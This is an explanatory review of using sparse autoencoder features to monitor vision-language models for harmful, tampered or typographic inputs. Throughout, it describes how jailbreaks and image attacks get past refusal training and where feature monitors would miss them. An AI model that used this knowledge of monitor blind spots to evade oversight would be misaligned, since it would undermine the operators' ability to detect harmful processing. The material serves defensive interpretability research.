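# Sparse autoencoder features as monitors of safety-relevant computation in vision-language models

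## Vision-language models, sparse autoencoders and the idea of reading safety from features

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a camera shows. Developers train them to decline harmful requests, but some people get around that training, sometimes through the image. One possible defence is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, because they may differ when the input is harmful or someone has tampered with it.

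A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that makes a model's activations easier to interpret. It is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few "features" out of many thousands, and people can name many of these features, such as a bridge, a knife or an apology. If the names are right, an operator could monitor a handful of features and raise an alarm when their values change. How far anyone should rely on such an alarm depends a good deal on how the model processes images.

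### From a photograph to an answer

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong et al., 2024) describes how LLaVA-1.5, an open-source VLM, processes an image and a text prompt, such as a photograph of a mug on a kitchen table and the question "What is on the table?". The software crops the photograph to a square and divides it into 576 patches. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. This encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give similar vectors to images and captions that belong together. A small network called the projector then converts each of the 576 vectors to the length the language model expects. In the first LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the projector was a single matrix multiplication.

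The converted vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model followed by the vectors for the words of the question, all in one sequence. Each layer adds to every token's vector the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next word, adds a word to the sequence, and repeats until it has an answer.

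Each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it, which matters a great deal for monitoring. In LLaVA the question comes after the image, so the image tokens' representations cannot depend on the question at any layer. The model can first combine information from the image and the question at the question's tokens.

Information about an object also stays largely in the image tokens at the object's location. Neo and colleagues replaced those tokens, and the ones next to them, with an average vector. Replacing about 33 of the 576 tokens made LLaVA-1.5 omit the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. They had picked simple images with one small instance of the target object, so the result may differ for crowded scenes. They also blocked attention between tokens and found that, in its middle to late layers, the model moves information about the object's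 identity to the last token position.

Newer models keep the same general design. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL, patch vectors enter the language model's context like any other token's vectors. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one image token. It also describes a second route, in which the model adds information from three levels of the vision encoder directly to the first three language layers. Qwen3.5 learned from mixed images and text from the start, but it still inserts image tokens into the text sequence, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

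### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE takes one activation vector x, say the residual stream at one token and one layer. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, its two halves are:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  (encoder)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec  (decoder)

The vector f has many more entries than x, and each entry is the activation of one feature. Each column of W_dec is that feature's decoder direction, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises

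L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S penalises having many features active, and λ sets the balance.

The common variants differ in the function σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. It relies on a penalty on the sum of the activations (L1) to keep most of them at zero, but that penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active features. The threshold helps because a feature's value is often slightly positive when its concept is absent. ReLU lets these small false activations through, and lowering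 the encoder's bias to remove them would reduce every true activation by the same amount.

In a small invented example, the activation is x = (3, 4, 0.5), all biases are zero, and the SAE has only four features.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Value before σ | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
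| "mug" | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "window" | (1, −0.7, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | (−1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 0, 0) = (3.2, 4, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.04. TopK and JumpReLU both drop the spurious "window" term and return x exactly.

If the first number of x rises from 3 to 3.4, "table" goes to 5.24 and "window" to 0.6, while "mug" stays at 0.5 because its encoder weight on that number is zero. JumpReLU keeps all three active, but TopK keeps only the largest two, so "mug" falls to zero even though nothing about the mug has changed. This is a concern for anyone monitoring changes in features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) avoided the problem by training a TopK autoencoder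 on GPT-4o and then replacing TopK with JumpReLU for monitoring, with a shared threshold that kept the average number of active features the same.

Reconstruction is never perfect in real models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore lie outside the features, where a feature monitor would not detect it.

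### Three kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered or composed to make a model err or drop its safety behaviour. The classic case is a small pixel perturbation, which changes many pixels, each by too little for a person to notice, and can make the model describe a photograph of a cat as a bus.

Typographic attacks use visible written words. A model shown a mug with a note reading "banana" on it may report a banana. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, traces the effect to early work on CLIP, which classified objects by their handwritten labels. It also cites an average accuracy loss of 26% across 99 models on *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,162 photographs of real objects with misleading words. Larger language models were less susceptible. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues,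 2025) located part of the mechanism in attention heads in the later half of CLIP's encoder, which carry written words into its summary of the image. Switching those heads off raised accuracy on a typographic test by up to 22% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%.

Some image-text pairs are harmful only in combination. The question "Can I dive in here?" is fine beside a photograph of a deep pool but dangerous beside one of a shallow pond. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,960 image-text pairs, half with a safe image and half with an unsafe one, and found that the models of the time struggled to tell them apart. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) includes the reverse case, in which the image or the prompt looks unsafe alone but the combination is safe.

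The danger in the pond example is hard for a monitor to detect. Nobody has altered the image, so a tampering detector would find nothing. In a model that places the image before the question, the image tokens cannot encode the danger either, because it arises only with the question.

### What "safety-relevant" may mean

Templeton and colleagues used "safety-relevant" loosely, for features with a plausible connection to harm, and warned against inferring much from their existence, because a model can represent lying without lying. For VLMs, the term covers at least three kinds of feature. A feature may indicate harmful content in the input, such as a weapon in a photograph. It may indicate that the model recognises harm or is about to refuse. Or it may indicate tampering, which can occur without any harmful content, as with the note on the mug.

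Whether a VLM refuses a request often doesn't match whether the image is harmful. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten VLMs on every combination of eight image conditions and three types of question. Qwen3.5-9B refused 98.1% of directly harmful requests that came with a harmful image, but only 17.5% of unrelated, innocent questions that came with one. If a feature tracked this model's refusals perfectly and were used to detect harmful images, it would catch nearly all of them in the first condition and miss more than four in five in the second. Those misses would not mean the feature was malfunctioning, since the model is right to answer an innocent question.

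The relation also varies between models. Li and colleagues gave all ten models the same neutral request, to list the steps of the activity in the picture. Refusal rates across models ranged from 10% to 93% for harmful pictures, and from 61% to 100% when the image showed the harmful request as written text. This suggests that much of the refusal mechanism responds to words, including words the model reads from an image.

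Models can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations in three text-only models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. The study focused on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests clustered mostly with those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they clustered with those for accepted harmless requests. Harmfulness and refusal readings can therefore disagree on the same input, including on successful jailbreaks, which a monitor is meant to catch.

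Something similar seems to hold for video. *V-DEAL* (2026) measured how strongly the internal states of six models aligned with a refusal direction. Alignment was usually weaker for harmful footage paired with a benign question than for explicitly harmful text. The study interprets this as a sign that the models often recognise the risk but fail to turn that recognition into a refusal. This is plausible, but a weak refusal signal alone can't prove that the models recognised the risk.

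### From a reading to a conclusion

An operator who sees a feature labelled "weapon" activate more strongly on a suspicious image can conclude that the model is processing something dangerous only if many assumptions hold.

Reading safety from a feature requires the feature's label to be right. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored well on an automated test because it covered every case where the feature was active, though it also covered a great many where it was not. A feature labelled "weapon" could just as well be a feature for metal objects.

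The feature also has to change when the computation of interest changes. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving the harmfulness signal mostly intact. A monitor that relies on a change in the harmfulness signal would miss such an attack.

It also has to change only for that reason, which is hard to ensure. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests without an image and 95.6% with a blank image. A refusal feature in that model might well rise because an image is present, whatever it shows. The TopK example above is another case of a change for the wrong reason.

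Finally, the model has to use the feature. A classifier trained on harmful and safe inputs may learn to detect weapons rather than whatever produces refusals, so Li and colleagues added a causal test. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over safe requests, measured how much the probability of a refusal fell, and compared the drop with those for 300 control neurons. For SAE features, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fixed one feature of CLIP's encoder at a chosen value on every image token, which added the corresponding concept to LLaVA's answers or removed it. This shows that the feature can steer the answer, but not that it does so at its ordinary values. Negative results can also mislead, because other neurons can compensate when one is silenced.

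The claim that a feature reveals the model's *safety processing* depends on this last link, but some monitors are useful without it. An alarm for tampered images, for example, is useful if it is right often enough, even if the model doesn't use the feature at all.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Three standard measures are used to judge whether a monitor is right often enough. Recall is the share of adversarial inputs that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that set it off. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

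If 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, for a precision of about 15%. On a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%, solely because attacks are more common there.

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on where the operator sets the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and ordinary ones 0.5 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC compares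 pairs, it does not depend on how rare attacks are. The detector above, scored as alarm or no alarm, has an AUROC of 0.925 on both sets of images, including the one on which five alarms in six are false.

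## Where the autoencoder is attached and which tokens it is trained on

A monitor's hits and false alarms depend first on where in the network the SAE is attached and which tokens it is trained on. An SAE in a suitable layer can still give poor readings on images if it was trained only on text.

### What each site can represent

Activations in the vision encoder depend only on the image. Features there can represent objects, textures or written words, so they could indicate tampering or visible harmful content. They can't indicate a refusal, because the activations are the same whether the user asks for a caption or for instructions to build the object shown.

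CLIP's image encoder produces one vector per patch, plus a vector called the CLS token that summarises the whole image. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, built a VLM that passes 256 patch vectors to the language model and leaves out the CLS token. An SAE trained on the CLS token of such a model might still detect tampered images, but it would be only indirect evidence of what the language model is processing, because the language model never receives that token.

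The projector runs without the question too, so its output can't reflect the request. Information can also be lost before it reaches the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patch vectors in blocks of sixteen and projects the resulting 256 into the language model. If a small written word adds 8 to a feature's value in one patch of a block and nothing in the other fifteen, it adds only 0.5 after averaging, and a feature with a threshold of 1 would no longer be active. The projector's output is therefore a better record of what the language model receives, but small alterations are probably easier to detect in the encoder.

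There is little direct evidence on projector features. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained one SAE on the projector output of LLaVA-1.5 and another at layer 6 of its language model. In the individual images they examined, the main active regions were the same at both sites, and additional patches became active at layer 6. They did not measure the overlap, and they call the result preliminary.

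In the language model, token position matters as much as the layer. Image tokens that come before the question can't reflect it, so only a feature at later tokens could indicate that the model has recognised a harmful combination, such as an image of a pond and a question about diving, or that it is about to refuse.

The table below assumes a model that puts the image first and lets each token attend only to earlier tokens. "Possible" means that the architecture allows such a feature, whether or not anyone has found one.

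| Site | Activations depend on | Harmful content | Recognition or refusal | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Image | Possible, if visible in the image alone | Impossible | Possible |
| Projector output | Image | Possible, if visible in the image alone | Impossible | Possible, unless averaging has removed it |
| Language model, image tokens | Image and any earlier text | Possible, if it does not depend on the question | Recognition of a harmful image at most | Possible |
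| Language model, later tokens | Image, question and answer so far | Possible, including harmful combinations | Possible | Possible, if attention has carried a trace of it there |

Later sections cover two systems that compare such choices directly. SAEgis tries nine sites for the autoencoder, and MMDiff tries different token masks, which are rules for which tokens to include.

### How clear the encoder's features are

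A feature is easier to monitor if it stands for one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduced a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble each other. For feature k, let aₙ be its activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest value over all images is 0 and the highest is 1. Let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity between images n and m according to a separate vision encoder, DINOv2. The score is then

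MS_k = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. It is an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if the feature is strongly active on both images.

If two photographs of knives have a similarity of 0.8, and photographs of a laptop and a beach each have a similarity of 0.1 to every other image, a feature active only on the two knives scores 0.8. If the feature's values are instead 1 and 0.5 on the knives, 0.5 on the laptop and 0 on the beach, the score drops to 0.475 / 1.25 = 0.38.

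The researchers trained SAEs on CLIP's CLS token, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object. The best original neuron in each layer scored only 0.01. The best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many features as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. But the top score overstates the quality of the widest SAEs, since a feature that is active on just two near-identical photographs would also score close to 1. Across all features, scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer and then fell. Keeping fewer features active also raised the scores but made reconstruction worse. The SAE explained 74.9% of the variance with 50 active features and 31.3% with one.

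In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people compared two sets of images and chose the one more focused on a single concept. The majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, not much better than guessing, when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when the difference was largest.

A high score can be misleading for safety purposes. A feature for harm in general would score low because it would have to be active on guns, pills and burning cars, which look nothing alike. A feature for typographic attacks would also score low, since misleading words can appear on any object. A feature for kitchen knives would score high but set off false alarms on cooking photographs. The score helps find features with a clear visual meaning, but someone still has to check whether that meaning is related to danger.

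Some precision is also lost between the encoder and the answer. When the researchers raised the activation of a feature for golden retrievers, LLaVA could start mentioning dogs of any breed.

### Using a text-only autoencoder on images

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and public ones already exist for several language models that developers have turned into VLMs. These SAEs can fail on images for two reasons. The developers may have changed the language model while training it to handle images, or image tokens may be unlike the text tokens the SAE was trained on.

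Venhoff and colleagues removed the first problem by design. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, and trained only a linear projector between them, leaving both models unchanged. They could then apply existing SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, at every layer. For 5,000 examples they measured two quantities over the image tokens:

E = average of ‖v − SAE(v)‖²

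S = average number of active features / number of features in the SAE

Here v is an image token's vector at a given layer, and SAE(v) is its reconstruction. A high E means text features describe the image token poorly. A high S means the SAE uses many features at once, which makes each harder to interpret.

Both quantities fell with depth and converged around layer 18 of 26. Raw errors are hard to compare across layers because activation sizes can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). It is more useful to compare them with errors on text at the same layer. Venhoff and colleagues included this comparison by describing the relevant visual information in words and running that text through the model.

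They also tested whether the features' labels fitted the images. For each of 1,000 examples, they discarded very common features, took the three strongest remaining ones across all image tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the picture. Matches became much more frequent in the middle-to-late layers and levelled off around layer 18 as well. They conclude that earlier layers are misaligned with the text features.

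This is a lenient test for a monitor because one correct label out of three is enough to pass, while an operator needs one particular feature to respond whenever its concept appears. The model was also fairly weak, answering 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a visual reasoning test, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The result may not carry over to VLMs whose developers also trained the language model.

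In a post they describe as work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied SAEs trained only on text to a LLaVA model built on the first Gemma 2B. The SAEs had 16,384 features. They used small photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and listed the features that appeared most often for each class. For dolphins, the top feature at layer 0 had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, the top feature was one for underwater animals and marine research, which appeared for 88 of 100 images.

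Some labels in the deeper layers were still wrong. At layer 12, photographs of clouds activated a feature for divine creation and celestial glory in 92 of 100 cases, and one for cloud computing in 89. At layer 10, one of the two most common features for these photographs concerned skin ageing. An operator who trusted the text labels would conclude that the model was processing data centres or dermatology. Similarly, a feature labelled "explosion" from text could respond to sunsets.

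Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier on the features to predict each photograph's class. Layer 10 worked best of the three they tried (6, 10 and 17), and they report that it nearly matched the vision encoder itself, which had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85. A classifier on the original activations at the end-of-image token reached only 0.48, but the comparison is uneven because the SAE features came from all 576 image tokens. High accuracy doesn't mean that the labels are right. The classifier can work as long as clouds activate the same features every time, even if those features are labelled "skin ageing" instead of "sky".

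The choice of vision encoder matters too. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined different vision encoders with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It found about five active visual features per image across layers with CLIP, but eight or nine with DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which were trained without captions. A normal range for this count measured with one encoder may therefore be wrong for another, even if the language model and its SAE stay the same.

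### What training on images adds

*SAE-V* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on text with SAEs trained on documents that mix images and text. It used three VLMs: LLaVA-NeXT-7B; Chameleon-7B, which turns text and images into a single token sequence; and Anole-7B, a Chameleon variant that can also generate images. The average number of active features varied greatly.

| Model | SAE trained on text | SAE trained on images and text |
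|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On Chameleon, the text-trained SAE was no longer sparse at all, which Lou and colleagues attribute to image tokens missing from its training data. On both Chameleon and Anole, it reconstructed activations worse than setting them all to zero. The Anole failure is more worrying for an operator because 62 active features looks normal, so counting active features would not have revealed the failure.

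In the same study, an SAE trained only on text had almost the same reconstruction loss whether its training activations came from LLaVA-NeXT or from Mistral-7B, the language model LLaVA-NeXT is built on. For this pair of models, at least, the failure came mostly from the lack of images in the SAE's training data rather than from changes to the language model.

The mixed-data SAEs did better on all three models, although the one for LLaVA-NeXT used twice as many active features, which makes low error easier. It even had about half the loss of the text-trained SAE on the language model alone. This is surprising, and may be partly because the two training sets contained different text.

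An SAE trained on both image and text tokens may learn one feature for a picture of a weapon and the word "weapon", or a separate feature for each, and which it does seems to depend on the layer. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on image and text tokens from captioned images, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Human raters interpreted 25 features per layer, once from the images that activated each feature and once from the text, and called a feature multimodal if the two interpretations matched. Representations of images and text were largely separate, but the share of multimodal features rose with depth.

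A monitor that relies on features found in text therefore seems to belong in a deep layer, but by then the model may have stopped using the image tokens. Rajaram and colleagues found that setting all image tokens to zero at an early layer made the model's descriptions incoherent, while doing so after layer 12 of 32 had a negligible effect on their coherence. In early and middle layers, where the image tokens still mattered, directions taken from text were no better than random ones at changing what the model described.

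The exact layer at which LLaVA-NeXT stops using its image tokens is uncertain. The test may have missed some lost information, because a coherent description can be wrong, and Neo and colleagues placed the transfer of object identity in the middle to late layers of LLaVA-1.5. Still, a monitor may not be most useful at the layers where text labels fit image tokens best. Gemma 2's features converged about 70% of the way through the model, while LLaVA-NeXT seemed to stop using its image tokens less than 40% of the way through.

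Olson and colleagues report more overlap in LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model to define a concept, such as a clock, without an image, and separately to describe a photograph of one. For nearly all the classes they examined, many of the same features were among the most active in both tasks. However, they took the features for the photograph from the model's written response, so both sets of features came from text about the concept, and the overlap does not show that image tokens share features with words.

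Labeling features from the images that activate them most also seems to work better in deeper layers. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues had a larger VLM describe what each feature's top images had in common, then measured how well the described object overlapped with the active patches. In LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the overlap was 0.30 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 25 and 0.40 at layer 32, compared with 0.005 for random images. The layer comparison covered only 100 features. One feature at layer 25 responded to written words, which a detector of typographic attacks would need, and had an overlap of 0.10.

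An SAE trained on data that includes images can still reconstruct some tokens poorly. Rajaram and colleagues replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing all tokens, including text, reduced it nearly to chance and left the model unable to respond coherently. They suspect that the training captions were too different from the test questions. The failure matters for monitoring because a monitor would look for refusals and harmful combinations at the text tokens.

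*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) instead trained on image tokens alone, at layer 26 of 35 in Gemma 4 E2B, with 280 image tokens per picture and no text prompt. That suits a study of visual concepts, but an operator would have no reason to trust the same SAE on question or answer tokens.

### Gemma Scope 2 and images

Google has released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3, which accepts both text and images. An operator who hopes to monitor images with these SAEs, rather than train new ones, would be relying on SAEs trained only on text. McDougall and colleagues trained them on activations from text drawn from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on conversations, taking users' prompts from two public datasets and generating the replies with Gemma. They also ran their standard evaluations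 on text.

SAEs trained only on text may still work on some images. Rajaram and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues used text-only SAEs on Claude and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. But an operator can't infer from this one success which other features will transfer, or at which layer. Layer 18 isn't a reliable guide for Gemma 3, which is a different model from Gemma 2 and has a different vision encoder from the one Venhoff and colleagues used.

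False alarms are a particular risk on the 256 tokens Gemma 3 uses for each image. McDougall and colleagues penalised features that were active too often, and with a strong enough penalty no feature was active on more than 10% of text tokens. That procedure doesn't limit how often a feature is active on image tokens. A feature that is rare in text could be active on all 256 tokens of every photograph, and a monitor with a threshold chosen on text would then raise an alarm whenever someone uploaded one.

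The tokens after the image are a more promising place for these SAEs because they are ordinary text tokens, though they now carry information from the picture. At either position, an operator would need to measure the reconstruction error and the number of active features on harmless images before drawing conclusions from adversarial ones. Further training on image tokens may also help. McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs to conversations by starting from existing ones instead of training from scratch, and the same could be tried with images.

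### Models where the image enters at several layers

In the models discussed so far, image information enters the language model only at its input. Qwen3-VL also adds information from three other levels of the vision encoder to the first three language layers. An SAE on the projector's main output would therefore cover only one of the four image inputs, and could miss an attack that altered a middle level of the encoder more than the last one.

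The extra inputs also make changes between layers harder to interpret. If a feature's activation on an image token is 2 after one layer and the corresponding feature's activation is 5 after the next, the increase might come from the language model's computation or from newly added encoder information. An SAE placed after the third layer receives the sum of all four inputs and avoids this problem, but its features don't show which input caused a change. To find that out, an operator also needs SAEs on the encoder levels.

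T5Gemma 2 departs further from the usual design by splitting its language model into an encoder that receives the image and a decoder that writes the answer (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). Each encoder token can use information from the tokens before and after it, so an image token can draw on a question that comes later. Harmful combinations could then show up at the image tokens, which can't happen in ordinary models, according to the table above.

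Every block of T5Gemma 2's decoder (26 in the 1B version) attends directly to the encoder's final output, so an SAE halfway through the decoder would miss any image information that later blocks take from the encoder. An SAE on the encoder's output would cover all the image information available to the decoder, but none of the answer generated so far. A monitor for both tampering and refusals would therefore probably need SAEs in both the encoder and the decoder.

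## How features come to be labelled safety-relevant

An SAE's features have no labels when training ends. A small model with 16,384 features at each of 26 layers has about 426,000 in total, too many to inspect by hand. To find the few that might concern safety, researchers compare activations on harmful and harmless inputs, read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, or have a language model write labels, and they usually combine these methods.

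### Comparing inputs with and without harm

Templeton and colleagues mostly searched for features in Claude 3 Sonnet using prompts about a concept of interest. The most active features on a single prompt often concerned its punctuation or syntax, so they used sets of prompts instead. They kept features active on every prompt in the set and dropped those also active on "negative" prompts without the concept.

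Negative examples mattered most for images, because some features were strongly active on many images regardless of what the images showed. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers dropped every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, and the top remaining feature was the one for the bridge.

The kind of feature a search finds depends on the comparison it uses. Comparing harmful with harmless requests finds features for harmful content, while comparing refused with answered requests finds features for refusal. *Dr. No* (2026) searches a VLM for features associated with abstaining from an answer or committing to one, rather than features for the objects in the picture. Comparing attacked with clean images finds features for tampering, and the detector in a later section uses this comparison to rank features.

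A comparison also picks up every other difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are longer, a feature for long prompts will look like a safety feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises this problem for text models. Step-by-step answers contain more words such as "Wait" and "But" than direct answers do, so a supposed reasoning feature may respond only to those words. The study tests for this by inserting such words into text without reasoning, and by having a language model write counterexamples. A similar test for a "violence" feature would be whether it responds to "How do I kill this process?" in a programming question.

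Safe and unsafe images are harder to match than texts, since a photograph of a street fight and one of a beach differ in almost everything. Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYPAIRS*, used an image-editing model to change only the detail that made a picture unsafe, such as an insulting gesture. This produced 1,510 pairs, after an automated check rejected 72% of the edits and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by hand. They made the pairs to test and train safety classifiers, not to select SAE features, but if a feature separated the two images in such pairs, it would be much harder to attribute this to differences unrelated to safety.

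It might also be harder to find. CLIP's vectors were more similar for the edited pairs than for the closest safe and unsafe images in an ordinary dataset, and LLaVA-1.5 made more mistakes on the pairs whose CLIP vectors were most similar.

### Reading examples and writing labels

To interpret a feature, Templeton and colleagues looked at the 20 texts that activated it most. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed label fitted text that activated the feature. These ratings, like the automated test that the label "stop" passed, cover only text that activates the feature, so they can't reveal attacks the feature misses.

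Some of the safety labels also fit the images that activated the features. A feature for insecure code was active on pictures of people bypassing security measures, and a feature for backdoors was active on pictures of hidden cameras. When the researchers set the insecure-code feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Even so, they said they had not shown that any such feature was useful for safety in practice.

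Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, automated most of this work for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that handles only text. They had a language model rewrite each harmful query to remove one concept while keeping the other wording as close as possible. The resulting 10,000 pairs covered politics, pornography, violence and terror. For n pairs, they scored each feature by

Precision = ΣQ_C / (ΣQ_C + ΣQ_D)

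Recall = ΣQ_C / n

where Q_C is 1 if the feature is active on the query with the concept and 0 otherwise, and Q_D is the same for the rewritten query. A feature had to exceed a threshold on both.

If a feature is active on 400 of 1,000 queries that contain the concept and on 40 of the 1,000 rewritten without it, its recall is 40% and its precision is 91%. That precision helps in choosing features, but it is a poor estimate of how often an alarm would be correct in use, because half of these queries contain the concept and a smaller share would in use.

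A reasoning model then wrote an explanation of each selected feature from examples at several levels of activation. Weng and colleagues tested each explanation by having a model use it to predict which segments of a text would activate the feature, then correlating the predictions with the actual activations. Using segments instead of single tokens cut the cost by 55%. The project labelled 1,758 features. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three explaining models, produced explanations with an average correlation of 0.33, and 80% of them exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for interpretability. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activity, so many of these labels are rough guides to when a feature will be active.

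The number of safety features also depended heavily on the SAE's settings. At the feed-forward output of layer 17, an SAE with 20 active features per token yielded 366 safety features, and one with 200 yielded 1,160. An SAE with 2,000 yielded none, although it had the lowest reconstruction error of all. A search may therefore find no feature for some danger because of the SAE rather than the model.

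Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, also worked only with text. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Their data consisted of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, mostly on grounds of safety. For each of 16,384 features they calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activation on preferred and rejected answers, and C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, whereas without C it would get the maximum score of 1.

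GPT-4o then rated the top features for safety relevance from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that received a 5. GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating to more than 80% of 500 randomly chosen features, and their ratings never differed by more than two points.

GPT-4o described the top feature, 1472, as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score of +0.59 means it was more active on the preferred answers, which should be the safer ones. The feature may respond to any discussion of such material, including a refusal that explains what is wrong with the request. If so, an operator who trusted the label and raised an alarm whenever the feature was active would flag good answers.

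As a group, the 32 features tracked what the datasets treat as safe. Shi and colleagues used them to pick 0.5% of the training pairs and swapped which answer counted as preferred. A 1B reward model trained on the altered data scored 83.1 on safety, down from 92.3, while its score on ordinary chat barely changed. Swapping the same number of pairs at random did no damage. This supports the selection as a whole but can't confirm the label of any single feature.

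### How many features pass by chance

Testing thousands of features will usually produce some false discoveries. A feature passes a test at the 1% level if a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Even if none of 16,384 features were related to harm, about 164 would pass. Across 26 layers of the same width, about 4,260 would.

Suppose 200 of the 16,384 features respond to harm and the test finds all of them. About 162 of the others also pass, so about 45% of the selected features are false positives.

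The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% threshold by the number of tests. A feature then needs a p-value below 0.0000006, which keeps the chance of even one false discovery under 1%. The correction can discard many real features, especially if the dataset is small.

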